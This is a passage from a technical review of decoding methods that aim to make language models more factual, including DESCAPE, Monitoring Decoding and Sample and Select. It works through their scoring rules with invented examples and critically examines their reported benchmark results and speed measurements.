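Ryu and colleagues choose the seven layers separately for each model:

1. Ask the model TriviaQA questions and keep the ones it answers correctly, so that gaps in its knowledge don't affect the result.
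2. Switch off the MLPs in layers 8 to 14 and measure the average drop in log-probability for the tokens of the correct answer.
3. Do the same for layers 12–18, 16–22, 20–26 and 24–30.
4. Select the span with the largest drop.

This procedure selected layers 12–18 in Llama and Qwen and 20–26 in Mistral, although Qwen's drop was spread more evenly across the spans. The search must be repeated for every new model, which the researchers list as a limitation.

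A large drop doesn't show that a span specialises in facts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified the set of attention heads and MLPs that mattered most for each of six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. Switching off one task's set generally hurt performance on the other tasks about as much, because the sets consisted largely of the same MLPs. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) also notes that researchers have changed a stored fact by editing layers other than the ones tracing pointed to.

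Ryu and colleagues' evidence for specialisation is that the signal is high for answers, names and numbers but close to zero for function words such as "of". But function words are often easy to predict from the words around them, so a model with seven MLPs missing may still get them right. So the signal could partly measure how hard a token is to predict, whether or not it involves a fact.

### High values as a warning

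DESCAPE penalises high signals because very high ones were more common among tokens in the false parts of wrong TruthfulQA answers than among the other tokens. Ryu and colleagues found this in all three models, after having a language model mark the false part of each answer.

This comparison doesn't control for the type of word. The false part of an answer is likely to be a name, a date or a similar phrase, while the rest includes many function words, which have signals near zero. High values would therefore be more common in the false parts even if true and false names had the same signal. Ryu and colleagues don't report a comparison limited to names and numbers, which would have separated the effect of falsehood from the effect of word type.

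*Attribution-Guided Decoding* (Komorowski, Golimblevskaia and colleagues, 2025) treats a similar kind of dependence as a good sign. The method takes up to five probable tokens and chooses the one that relies most on attention heads associated with stored knowledge. The paper also reports better factual accuracy. The two methods measure different parts of the model, so their results don't strictly conflict, but they make it harder to be confident about what a high value means. Attribution-Guided Decoding also needs more computation, because it has to trace each candidate's score backwards through the model.

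### Predicting the signal

The real signal requires two forward passes at each step, one with the MLPs on and one with them off. DESCAPE replaces the second pass with a probe that takes the hidden state (the activation vector at the end of the chosen span) and the candidate's embedding (the vector by which the model represents that token). All candidates for continuing the same text share a hidden state, so the program only has to swap in each candidate's embedding.

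The probe is a three-layer network. For Llama it has about two million adjustable numbers, far more than CoDec's 4,097 but far fewer than the model's eight billion. To collect training data, Ryu and colleagues had each model respond to prompts from Dolly, a public collection of questions and instructions, using 1,000 prompts for Llama and 3,000 for the others. At every step, they recorded the real signal for the ten most probable tokens. They trained the probe to reproduce these values, with extra weight on the high ones.

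The approximation is fairly rough on new questions. On TruthfulQA, the rank correlation between the predicted and real signals was 0.62 for Llama, 0.54 for Mistral and 0.52 for Qwen, where 1 means identical rankings.

### The scoring rule

With $\hat\delta(v)$ as the predicted signal, each candidate's score is

$$S(v) = \log p(v) - 0.5\,\max\bigl(0,\ \hat\delta(v) - 3.0\bigr) + 0.3\cdot\mathbf{1}\bigl[0.5 \le \hat\delta(v) < 3.0\bigr]$$

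The second term is a penalty that grows as the signal rises above 3.0. The third term is a fixed bonus for signals between 0.5 and 3.0, a range that Ryu and colleagues interpret as normal use of factual knowledge. Signals below 0.5, typical of function words, leave the score unchanged.

For the Pilgrims question, suppose the probe predicts a signal of 5.0 for Plymouth and 2.0 for Provincetown (the signals and probabilities are invented):

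| Candidate | Probability | Log-probability | Signal | Adjustment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plymouth | 0.6 | −0.51 | 5.0 | −0.5 × (5.0 − 3.0) = −1.00 | −1.51 |
| Provincetown | 0.3 | −1.20 | 2.0 | +0.30 | −0.90 |

Provincetown moves ahead despite having half the probability. Plymouth would have stayed in front if its signal had been below about 3.8.

DESCAPE keeps five partial answers and considers the twelve most probable next tokens for each, which makes 60 candidates per step. As in any beam search, it keeps the five candidates with the highest running totals. Plymouth would probably be among the five kept at this first step, but its later tokens would have to make up a deficit of 0.61. At the end, DESCAPE adjusts the totals for length and returns the answer with the highest adjusted total.

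The same thresholds have very different effects on the three models. On Llama, the median of the positive predicted signals is 3.1, so more than half of them are penalized. On Qwen, fewer than a tenth of all predicted signals exceed 3.0.

Ryu and colleagues also tried setting the thresholds from each model's own distribution of signals. For Llama, this changed the bonus range to 3.1–7.4, so DESCAPE rewarded values that it had previously penalised. The TruthfulQA score fell by only half a point, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that signals in that range warn of an error.

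### Results by model

Because DESCAPE is itself a beam search, ordinary beam search is the most informative baseline. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Measure | Model | Greedy | Beam search | DESCAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Llama | 47.1 | 44.9 | 67.2 |
| | Mistral | 47.0 | 48.2 | 47.9 |
| | Qwen | 40.7 | 41.4 | 40.8 |
| TruthfulQA: truthful | Llama | 62.9 | 63.6 | 62.0 |
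| | Mistral | 66.3 | 66.9 | 67.6 |
| | Qwen | 65.0 | 65.5 | 66.4 |
| TruthfulQA: informative | Llama | 69.9 | 71.3 | 78.2 |
| | Mistral | 62.3 | 63.2 | 65.3 |
| | Qwen | 60.9 | 62.7 | 62.8 |
| TruthfulQA: True\*Info | Llama | 44.4 | 44.9 | 48.5 |
| | Mistral | 41.6 | 42.6 | 43.4 |
| | Qwen | 39.7 | 41.5 | 42.2 |

The improvement in Llama's biographies is the largest result in the paper, and neither of the other models had a comparable gain. Shorter biographies probably don't explain all of it. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), accuracy fell only from 94.5% to 90.5% as biographies grew from 100 words to about 500. The examples in Ryu and colleagues' paper also suggest that DESCAPE can be more specific than greedy decoding. Llama's greedy biography of George Washington included the false claim that he graduated from the College of William & Mary. The DESCAPE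 version, which was about the same length, left this out and gave his parents' names and the dates of his birth and death. But the paper doesn't report the biographies' average length or number of facts, so many of them may have contained less information.

With DESCAPE, Llama's combined score on TruthfulQA rose only because its answers were more informative. Its share of false answers rose slightly, from 37.1% to 38.0%. If every uninformative answer counts as truthful, as refusals do, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 32.8% to 40.2%. Truthfulness improved for Mistral and Qwen, but by less than one percentage point over beam search.

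### How much of the gain comes from the signal

Ryu and colleagues ran DESCAPE's search on Llama with the penalty and bonus both set to zero, using 100 examples from each benchmark. The FActScore was 57.8 without the signal and 61.6 with it. This 3.8-point gain is much smaller than the 20-point gap between DESCAPE and greedy decoding in the main results, though the samples differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, 57.8 is well above the 47.1 for greedy decoding and the 44.9 for ordinary beam search, so other features of DESCAPE's search, such as its length adjustment and stopping rule, may account for much of the improvement.

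On TruthfulQA, adding the signal raised True\*Info from 43.6 to 52.8, and the penalty contributed more than the bonus. However, a second run of the full method scored only 48.2. Since the two runs differed by nearly five points, 100 examples are too few to measure the effect precisely.

Using the real signal instead of the probe slightly lowered True\*Info for all three models, to 46.7 for Llama, 43.3 for Mistral and 41.0 for Qwen. Mistral's truthfulness was 60.2%, compared with 67.6% with the probe and 66.3% with greedy decoding. The probe may have learned something more useful than the signal it imitates, or some of these differences may be noise. Either way, the results don't support the original interpretation of the signal, because the real signal should have improved them if it is what makes DESCAPE work.

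### Exact match and longer answers

On Natural Questions, the share of Llama's responses that exactly matched a reference answer fell from 10.1% to 1.8%. Ryu and colleagues attribute the drop partly to longer responses. DESCAPE's responses averaged 44 tokens, compared with 12 for greedy decoding, and a correct name inside a sentence doesn't count as an exact match. The prompt was also ambiguous, with instructions to answer both in one sentence and with a short phrase or name.

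In the first of three tests of this explanation, they counted a response as correct if it contained the reference answer anywhere. The dataset labels in these results appear to be switched, because Qwen's score on TriviaQA (25.4%) is lower than its exact-match score (48.1%), which is impossible when every exact match also contains the answer. With the labels switched back, Llama's score on Natural Questions rises from 41.9% with greedy decoding to 49.6% with DESCAPE. This is good evidence that the collapse in exact matches doesn't reflect a similar loss of knowledge. It is weaker evidence of an improvement, because a response nearly four times as long has more chances to include the right answer.

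In the second test, the researchers told the models to answer with only the name or short phrase. DESCAPE's exact-match score for Llama rose by 13 points, but they don't report how much the same instruction helped greedy decoding, so it is unclear whether DESCAPE caught up with it.

The third test covered steps where the model already ranked the correct token first. DESCAPE's scoring kept that token first 97.9% of the time for Llama on Natural Questions, and at least as often for every other combination of model and dataset. DESCAPE therefore rarely displaced a correct token, but this test didn't measure how often it fixes a wrong choice.

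DESCAPE does correct some wrong answers. When a TriviaQA question asked for a town near Versailles famous for its porcelain, greedy decoding answered Nevers, and DESCAPE correctly answered Sèvres. DESCAPE raised Llama's exact-match score on that benchmark from 35.7% to 39.8%, though ordinary beam search reached 53.6%.

### Speed and early stopping

On an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, Llama took 24.96 milliseconds per token with greedy decoding on TruthfulQA. DESCAPE took 27.53 milliseconds, or 1.10 times as long, and ordinary beam search took 38.45, or 1.54 times as long. DESCAPE was faster than beam search even though it does the same kind of search with a probe added, probably largely because the two searches stop at different times.

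The candidates in a beam search can finish at different times. Suppose one answer is complete after 20 tokens while four others are unfinished. The program could return the complete answer immediately or continue in case another ends with a higher score. If it continues for 20 more steps and then returns the first answer anyway, it has run twice as many steps for the same 20 tokens.

DESCAPE stops when the best finished answer has a higher length-adjusted score than the current score of every unfinished one. This rule cut latency from 56.1 to 27.5 milliseconds per token on 100 TruthfulQA questions, and from 34.7 to 22.6 on FActScore. Without it, DESCAPE would probably be slower than ordinary beam search.

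*When to Finish?* (Huang, Zhao and Ma, 2018) proved that a similar stopping rule is safe when the score is the total log-probability. Each new token can only lower that total, so an unfinished answer that is already behind can never catch up. The paper also pointed out that adjusting for length or rewarding each word breaks this guarantee, and DESCAPE does both. With its bonus of 0.3, any token in the bonus range with a probability above 0.74 increases the total. DESCAPE can therefore stop before it finds the answer that its own scoring rule ranks highest.

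Early stopping didn't hurt the answers in Ryu and colleagues' tests. True\*Info was 48.2 with it and 48.0 without, and accuracy on FreshQA, a set of questions that includes recent events and false premises, was 55% with it and 47% without. Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search*, also found that a version of beam search that continues for longer produced worse news summaries than one that stops sooner, and often worse ones than greedy decoding. They urged researchers to specify which version they use.

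Ryu and colleagues ran the ordinary beam-search baseline with Hugging Face's Transformers library but don't specify its stopping setting. According to the *Transformers documentation*, the library stops by default when a better answer is very unlikely, so the baseline probably also stopped early, under a different rule. The comparison between 1.10 and 1.54 therefore doesn't isolate the overhead of the confidence score. Running both searches with the same stopping rule would have isolated it.

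DESCAPE with the real signal took 53.57 milliseconds per token on Llama, almost twice as long as with the probe, and the slowdown was similar on the other two models. Even with the probe, the model has to process five partial answers at every step, though it can batch them as CoDec does.

### False alarms and missing knowledge

Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that the probe can penalise correct tokens. Of the candidates whose real signal was below 3.0, the probe placed 6.0% above that level for Llama, 5.4% for Mistral and 2.8% for Qwen. These figures count only disagreements between the probe and the real signal, so they leave out correct names with a high real signal, which DESCAPE would also penalise.

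The effect on whole answers can be larger. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, DESCAPE answered 35.7% of questions correctly, compared with 34.7% for ordinary beam search. DESCAPE got about 15% of the questions that beam search had answered correctly wrong, but it correctly answered a larger number that beam search had got wrong. The researchers recommend using it only for prompts where factual accuracy matters, and they haven't tested it on creative writing.

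DESCAPE also can't distinguish between a model that lacks a fact and one that has the fact but is about to write something else. Ryu and colleagues designed it for the second case, and chose the layers using only questions that the models could answer. They suggest that future versions could use the signal to trigger a refusal, but this would first require a way to detect missing knowledge.

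## Monitoring Decoding: resampling only the passages a larger model doubts

CoDec and DESCAPE take their confidence scores from the model that writes the answer, so neither can supply a fact that the model never learned. *Monitoring Decoding* (Chang, Cao and Lin, 2025) uses a larger reference model, which may have learned the fact, to check the smaller working model's answer every few tokens. If the reference model gives a passage a much lower probability than the working model did, the program searches for a replacement before continuing the answer.

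### Why resample only a few tokens

Chang and colleagues note that sampling several whole answers can fail when a model is very confident in a wrong token, because most samples then repeat it. If the token has a probability of 0.99, eight independent samples will all contain it 92% of the time, in which case voting cannot remove it. In the paper's opening example, the most consistent answer contains the wrong number 24, and replacing that token with "It" leads the model to a correct answer. The researchers conclude that only a few critical tokens cause factual errors, so a program can regenerate those and keep the rest of the answer.

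Their measurements modestly support this claim. The method regenerated between 10% and 39% of the tokens, depending on the model and the task. These figures overstate the share of faulty tokens, because the method replaces three tokens at a time. The lowest share for TriviaQA in the paper's table is 17.9%. The paper's text gives 10.1%, but the table lists that figure for a set of maths problems.

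Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *R2R*, which compares versions of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. The large version wrote 7.6 million tokens, and the small version would have chosen a different token at 10.8% of positions. The researchers had the large version finish the sentence from each alternative, and a third model judged whether the meaning had changed. The meaning changed for only 4.9% of all tokens, though the share was 9.7% in answers to general questions. So a small share of tokens does account for the difference between the two models' answers. This isn't quite what Chang and colleagues claim, because the large model's choice can also be wrong.

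### The acceptance rule

The working model first writes three tokens by greedy decoding. The program then computes a weighted sum of probability ratios:

$$r = \sum_{s=1}^{3} w_s\,\frac{p^*(y_s)}{p(y_s)}$$

Here $p(y_s)$ is the probability of token $s$ under the working model, given the text before it, and $p^*(y_s)$ is its probability under the reference model. A ratio of 1 means that the two models are equally confident in the token. The weight $w_s$ is one divided by the number of answer tokens that precede it. The program accepts the passage if

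$$\min(1, r) > \gamma_0 \sum_{s=1}^{3} w_s$$

where $\gamma_0$ is a setting between 0 and 1. At zero, every passage passes and the method reduces to greedy decoding.

Suppose that the working model has written "The Pilgrims first" and continues with "came ashore at" and then "Plymouth in December". Counting each word as one token, setting $\gamma_0$ to 0.7 and inventing the probabilities gives:

| Token | Working model | Reference model | Ratio | Weight | Ratio × weight |
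|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| came | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 1/3 | 0.267 |
| ashore | 0.60 | 0.66 | 1.1 | 1/4 | 0.275 |
| at | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 1/5 | 0.200 |
| **First passage** | | | | 0.783 | **0.742** |
| Plymouth | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 1/6 | 0.017 |
| in | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 1/7 | 0.143 |
| December | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 1/8 | 0.113 |
| **Second passage** | | | | 0.435 | **0.272** |

The first passage needs a score above 0.7 × 0.783 = 0.548, and it passes with 0.742. The second needs more than 0.304 and fails with 0.272.

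The passage fails only narrowly, even though the reference model gives Plymouth a tenth of the probability that the working model does. Once Plymouth is in the text, both models assign "in December" a high probability, and those two tokens raise the total. With $\gamma_0$ at 0.5, the passage would pass even if the reference model gave Plymouth a probability of zero. The sum can therefore hide a single wrong name, the kind of error the method is meant to catch.

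Chang and colleagues chose declining weights because early tokens influence all the later ones. But the same weights appear on both sides of the rule and largely cancel out. A passage therefore passes if its weighted average ratio is above $\gamma_0$, wherever it is in the answer, except at the very start, where the cap of 1 can matter. The weights matter only within a passage, where they differ little.

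The rule is adapted from speculative decoding, which speeds up a large model by having a small one draft several tokens that the large one then checks in a single forward pass. The large model accepts each token with probability $\min(1, p^*/p)$ and corrects the first one it rejects. Fu and colleagues note that, in theory, the result matches what the large model would have written alone. Monitoring Decoding loses this guarantee because it judges three tokens together and takes the replacements from the small model.

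### Searching for a replacement

After a rejection, the program goes back to the start of the passage and builds a small tree:

1. Take the working model's two most probable next tokens.
2. Extend each by its own two most probable next tokens, which gives four paths.
3. Score the paths by the ratio of the two models' probabilities, and keep the best two.
4. Extend those two in the same way, and return the best of the resulting four.

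This procedure examines ten candidate tokens in all. In the example, if Provincetown has a probability of 0.3 under the working model and 0.75 under the reference model, its ratio is 2.5, far above Plymouth's 0.1. If Provincetown had been the working model's third choice, the tree would not have contained it.

Ranking by the ratio can also favour the wrong candidate. A token with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.10 has a ratio of 5 and would rank above Provincetown, although the reference model assigns Provincetown a far higher probability. Limiting the search to two candidates per path makes such cases rarer.

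On TriviaQA, accuracy rose considerably when the search considered two candidates per path instead of one, but it rose little beyond six. Chang and colleagues attribute this levelling off to pruning, since the search keeps only two paths at each step, however many candidates it considers. Tokens that the working model ranks seventh or lower are also probably seldom right.

### Accuracy

Chang and colleagues tested three pairs of instruction-tuned models, each with a working model and a larger reference model: Llama-2-7B with Llama-2-70B, Llama-3-8B with Llama-3-70B, and Google's Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-27B (B stands for billion parameters). The table also includes greedy decoding and three methods that use agreement between samples. Universal self-consistency (USC) has the model pick the most consistent of its sampled answers. Fine-grained self-consistency (FSC) has it write a new answer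 from the segments that the samples share, and Integrative Decoding (ID) uses agreement when choosing each token. GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths problems. The figures are percentages of correct answers, or of truthful answers for TruthfulQA.

| Question set | Working model | Greedy | USC | FSC | ID | Monitoring Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama-2 | 64.8 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 59.3 | 72.1 |
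| | Llama-3 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 74.2 | 77.0 | 80.8 |
| | Gemma-2 | 54.0 | 54.5 | 54.8 | 41.7 | 64.6 |
| Natural Questions | Llama-2 | 36.6 | 38.6 | 33.5 | 33.1 | 40.5 |
| | Llama-3 | 39.6 | 37.0 | 38.7 | 38.5 | 47.4 |
| | Gemma-2 | 23.0 | 23.9 | 24.0 | 19.0 | 31.0 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-2 | 38.2 | 39.4 | 39.5 | 40.9 | 44.1 |
| | Llama-3 | 43.6 | 42.9 | 46.5 | 41.9 | 47.1 |
| | Gemma-2 | 45.5 | 40.6 | 49.0 | 46.5 | 54.7 |
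| GSM8K | Llama-2 | 24.2 | 23.4 | 23.7 | 10.9 | 27.5 |
| | Llama-3 | 81.4 | 73.9 | 80.9 | 73.1 | 85.2 |
| | Gemma-2 | 60.9 | 49.6 | 60.9 | 48.3 | 79.9 |

Monitoring Decoding has the highest score in every row. Unlike CoDec, it substantially improves scores on TriviaQA and Natural Questions as well as TruthfulQA. Refusals don't explain the TruthfulQA gains, because the share of informative answers stayed between 95% and 98% for all three models. Its smallest lead, 0.6 points over fine-grained self-consistency with Llama-3, amounts to two or three of the 409 questions.

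The paper contains some arithmetic errors. For instance, it gives Gemma-2 a True\*Info of 50.2, although 54.7% times 96.8% is 52.9%. It also lists Integrative Decoding's TriviaQA result with Llama-2 as a gain of 5.5 points, although the reported score of 59.3% is 5.5 points below greedy decoding. If the gain is right, Integrative Decoding actually scored 70.3%, close to Monitoring Decoding's 72.1%.

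### Speed

Chang and colleagues measured speed with Llama-2 on TriviaQA, using one A100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory and a batch size of one:

| Method | Milliseconds per token | Relative to greedy | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 19.94 | 1.00 | 50.68 |
| Monitoring Decoding | 113.78 | 5.70 | 18.99 |
| Integrative Decoding | 183.13 | 9.18 | 5.46 |
| Universal self-consistency | 245.76 | 12.32 | 4.06 |
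| Fine-grained self-consistency | 316.72 | 15.88 | 3.15 |

The latency and throughput figures for Monitoring Decoding don't match. A latency of 113.78 milliseconds per token equals about 8.8 tokens per second, but the listed throughput is 18.99 tokens per second, or about 53 milliseconds per token. The two measures agree closely for the other methods. Monitoring Decoding is 5.7 times slower than greedy decoding if the latency figure is right, or 2.6 times slower if the throughput figure is right.

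The sampling methods used eight samples in this test but four in the accuracy tests. If their time per token is proportional to the number of samples, the four-sample versions would take about 4.6 to 7.9 times as long as greedy decoding. That range includes Monitoring Decoding's 5.7, so its speed advantage over them may be small or absent.

Chang and colleagues also don't say how they ran the reference model on the GPU. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters occupies 140 gigabytes, far more than the GPU can hold, so they must have compressed it or kept part of it elsewhere. Either choice would affect the timing. Meta's paper, *Llama 2* (2023), describes hosting its largest models on eight A100s. Greedy decoding with the 7-billion-parameter model needs only about 14 gigabytes.

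Testing with a batch size of one also does not show how difficult it is to coordinate two models on a busy server. *TokenRouter* (2026), which presents a serving system for programs that switch models from token to token, explains that a request often has to wait because its next model is still processing an earlier batch.

### The reference model answering alone

Chang and colleagues don't report how accurate the reference models are by themselves, so readers can't tell how much Monitoring Decoding improves on simply asking the larger model. Its gains over the sampling methods don't show this either, because those methods could draw only on the working model's knowledge.

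Other papers report results for the same or closely related models. *InstructRAG* (2024), a paper on answering questions with retrieved documents, includes results for both Llama-3 models without retrieval. Like Chang and colleagues, it checks whether the reference answer appears anywhere in the response. *Llama 2* gives results for the base models, without chat training. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) gives scores for both Gemma-2 models on GSM8K-style problems.

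| Models and question set | Working model → Monitoring Decoding | Small model → large model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, TriviaQA | 72.4 → 80.8 | 69.4 → 80.6 |
| Llama-3, Natural Questions | 39.6 → 47.4 | 46.6 → 57.9 |
| Llama-2, TriviaQA | 64.8 → 72.1 | 65.8 → 82.4 |
| Llama-2, GSM8K | 24.2 → 27.5 | 14.6 → 56.8 |
| Gemma-2, school maths | 60.9 → 79.9 | 42.0 → 90.0 |

Prompts and question samples differ between the two columns, so small differences mean little. On Llama-3 with TriviaQA, Monitoring Decoding scores about the same as the large model. In the other four rows, the large model is roughly 10 to 29 points ahead. Most of the improvement on trivia could therefore come from the reference model's knowledge.

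Some of it may still be knowledge that the working model had but would not have used, since every replacement comes from its own two most probable tokens. But even with only two options per token, the reference model can greatly influence the answer. Fu and colleagues' small model agreed with the large one on 89% of tokens, so a few corrections can produce an answer that the small model would not have reached by itself.

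Access to a better model doesn't guarantee a large gain, however. On GSM8K, the larger Llama-2 leads by about 42 points, yet Monitoring Decoding gained only 3.3. The working model's top two tokens may seldom include the next step of a correct calculation, or the acceptance rule may fail to flag the steps where the working model goes wrong.

Fu and colleagues did include the control in their evaluation. Their method, R2R, trains a small classifier to predict from the small model's output which tokens the large model should write. Averaged across mathematics, coding and science questions, the small model got 10% right, the large model 50% and the mixture 46%, with the large model writing 11 to 15% of the tokens. On the mathematics problems, R2R took 218 seconds per answer and the large model 498. The faster of two speculative decoding methods took 244 seconds and in principle keeps the large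 model's full accuracy.

Speculative decoding with the same pair of models is therefore the most important baseline for Monitoring Decoding. By a rough count, an accepted three-token passage takes one forward pass of the large reference model, and a rejected one takes about four, one for the check and one for each level of the tree. With 27% of tokens regenerated, as for Llama-2 on TriviaQA, the average is 0.6 passes per token, compared with one when the large model generates all the text. This saves 40% of the passes, but the large model alone probably scores about ten points higher on that benchmark. *SFAD* (2026), a later method that also builds on speculative decoding, does include a comparison with greedy decoding by the larger of its two models.

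Researchers have misjudged other decoding methods because their experiments lacked a control. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) examined contrastive decoding, which had seemed to make image descriptions more accurate. In free-form text, the improvement came from an accompanying rule that moved sampling closer to greedy decoding, and the contrast between two sets of probabilities contributed nothing. Chang and colleagues used greedy decoding as their baseline, so this explanation doesn't apply to their results. A test with a reference model no more accurate than the working model would show how much the search achieves without extra knowledge.

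### When a second model is a good judge

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) comes close to such a test, but it scores finished answers without changing them. The score is a second model's perplexity on the first model's answer, computed in a single forward pass. Perplexity is high when the second model assigns the answer's tokens low probability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The size of the second model's advantage in accuracy made no difference on MMLU.

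The accuracy gap between the two models did matter on TriviaQA, where the average AUROC was 0.78 for pairs with a large gap and 0.59 for pairs with a small one. The choice of judge could also determine whether a second model helped. For trivia answers by a Llama model with one billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.94 with Llama-3-8B as the judge and 0.74 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.85 for the small model's own perplexity. On factual questions, a second model's confidence seems to be useful mainly when that model is more accurate, which fits the comparison with the large models alone.

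Gorbett and Jana also tried having the second model write its own answer and checking whether the two answers matched. For pairs with an accuracy gap of more than five points, this raised the AUROC on GSM8K from 0.62 to 0.90. Writing an answer takes more computation than reading one, but it also provides an answer from the better model. The researchers add that perplexity can penalise a correct answer for unfamiliar phrasing. Monitoring Decoding's ratio has the same weakness, since a reference model that gives "landed" a higher probability than "came ashore" lowers the score of a correct passage that uses the second phrase.

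A larger model from the same family may also share the smaller one's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two Llama models, one built on the other, gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Across many models, such agreement was higher for related models and for more accurate ones. Each of Chang and colleagues' three pairs comes from a single family. If both models in a pair give Plymouth a probability of 0.6, its ratio is 1 and the method doesn't flag it. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't correct an answer when the training data lacked the relevant fact, and they suggest adding an external source of knowledge.

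## Sample and Select and Integrative Decoding: agreement between samples as the confidence score

Agreement methods sample several continuations from one model and favour whatever the samples have in common, so they don't need the second, larger model that Monitoring Decoding requires. Self-consistency measures agreement by counting identical final answers, but two biographies or two summaries are almost never identical. Methods for open-ended text therefore need another way to measure how much samples agree.

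### Ranking replies by entailment

*Sequence-Level Certainty Reduces Hallucination In Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*, by Yixin Wan and colleagues, introduced an early method called certainty-based response ranking. The paper studies chatbots that must reply in line with a given passage of text. A reply counts as faithful if the passage supports it. The method samples several replies and returns the one with the highest certainty, which is measured in one of two ways.

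The first measure is the average log-probability of the reply's tokens. The second is based on entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, so "They landed at Provincetown in 1620" entails "They landed in 1620", but the reverse doesn't hold. A classifier estimates the probability that two replies support each other in this sense, and a reply's agreement score is the sum over all N samples:

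$$\mathrm{AS}(s_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathrm{Entailment}(s_i, s_j)$$

Ranking by agreement usually did worse than ranking by probability. On one dataset, a small GPT-2 model using top-p sampling was faithful 91.2% of the time without ranking. Choosing among five replies raised this to 95.7% with agreement and 97.6% with probability. Across four models, two kinds of random sampling and three datasets, probability did better in 23 of 24 comparisons. When the candidates came from beam search instead, agreement did better in 7 of 12.

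One possible reason is that random sampling sometimes draws an unlikely token, which the average probability detects directly, whereas beam search has already discarded most such candidates. If so, ranking by probability mainly filters out bad candidates that sampling introduced, and greedy decoding might have worked about as well. Wan and colleagues compared their method only with beam search and random sampling, so we can't tell from their results whether this is the case.

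### Sample and Select, one sentence at a time

Malon and Zhu (2024), in *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses*, apply agreement while the text is still being written. Their method, Sample and Select, has five steps:

1. From the text so far, sample five next sentences, using top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9.
2. For each word in a sentence, count how many of the five sentences contain it. The sentence's score is the average of these counts.
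3. Set the score to zero if the sentence lacks a subject or a verb.
4. Append the sentence with the highest score, and sample five new ones from there.
5. Stop once any of the samples ends its answer after the current sentence.

For a sentence $s_i$ with words $w_i^1, \dots, w_i^{m_i}$ and $n$ samples, the score is

$$\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j=1}^{m_i}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[w_i^j \in s_k\bigr]$$

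Here is the calculation for three invented samples about the Pilgrims:

| Sentence | Count for each word | Score |
|---|---|---|
| They landed at Plymouth | 3, 3, 3, 1 | 10/4 = 2.50 |
| They landed at Provincetown | 3, 3, 3, 2 | 11/4 = 2.75 |
| They first landed at Provincetown | 3, 1, 3, 3, 2 | 12/5 = 2.40 |

The second sentence scores highest because two samples name Provincetown and only one names Plymouth. The third is the best answer to where the Pilgrims first landed, but it ranks last, below the incorrect Plymouth sentence, because no other sample contains "first". The score is an average, so every rare word lowers it. A fourth sample that read only "They landed" would get the maximum score of 4, since all four sentences would contain both words. The score therefore favours sentences that say less, as Xiao and Wang's captioning penalty did.

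### News summaries and the 30% gain

Malon and Zhu tested the method on summaries of news articles, 175 from each of two collections, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. A summary is factual in this test if the article supports it, whether or not the article is right. They measured this automatically with SummaC, which estimates how strongly the article entails each sentence of the summary, and QAFactEval, which checks whether the summary and the article give the same answers to a set of questions. Higher scores are better on both.

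| Measure | Articles | Model | Greedy | Top-p | Beam search | Sample and Select |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | CNN/Daily Mail | Llama 2 13B | 0.447 | 0.448 | 0.474 | 0.619 |
| | | Mistral 7B | 0.423 | 0.412 | 0.447 | 0.505 |
| | XSum | Llama 2 13B | 0.356 | 0.378 | 0.386 | 0.522 |
| | | Mistral 7B | 0.413 | 0.387 | 0.420 | 0.474 |
| QAFactEval | CNN/Daily Mail | Llama 2 13B | 0.595 | 0.599 | 0.637 | 0.642 |
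| | | Mistral 7B | 0.552 | 0.531 | 0.608 | 0.557 |
| | XSum | Llama 2 13B | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.616 | 0.600 |
| | | Mistral 7B | 0.575 | 0.538 | 0.621 | 0.559 |

The paper's abstract reports a relative gain of 30%. This figure applies to SummaC with Llama 2, where Sample and Select beats beam search by 31% on one collection and 35% on the other. With Mistral, it leads by 13% on both. The 30% is also not measured against the strongest competitor with Llama 2, which runs the same loop but scores sentences with a formula from SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method for detecting false statements. That version scored 0.550 and 0.425, so Sample and Select leads it by about 13% and 23%.

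The top-p column serves as a control, because choosing one of the five sentences at random at every step would amount to ordinary top-p sampling. The rise from 0.448 to 0.619 therefore comes mostly from the agreement score, though the grammar check and the stopping rule may also contribute. The stopping rule probably produces shorter summaries, because if each sample has a 20% chance of ending after a given sentence, at least one of the five will end there 67% of the time.

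Continuing from the chosen sentence also matters. When the researchers sampled complete summaries first and then picked sentences from them, Llama 2 scored 0.510 on SummaC for CNN/Daily Mail. This fits the evidence that early errors spread, since a discarded sentence can still influence the sentences that follow it in the same sample.

The results on QAFactEval are much less favourable. Beam search beats Sample and Select in three of the four comparisons, and even greedy decoding beats it with Mistral on XSum. Malon and Zhu suggest that their method may correct details that QAFactEval's questions don't cover. Beam search is a strong baseline for this task in general. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) compared it with greedy decoding and random sampling on four models and two datasets, and beam search produced the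 summaries most consistent with the source in all eight cases.

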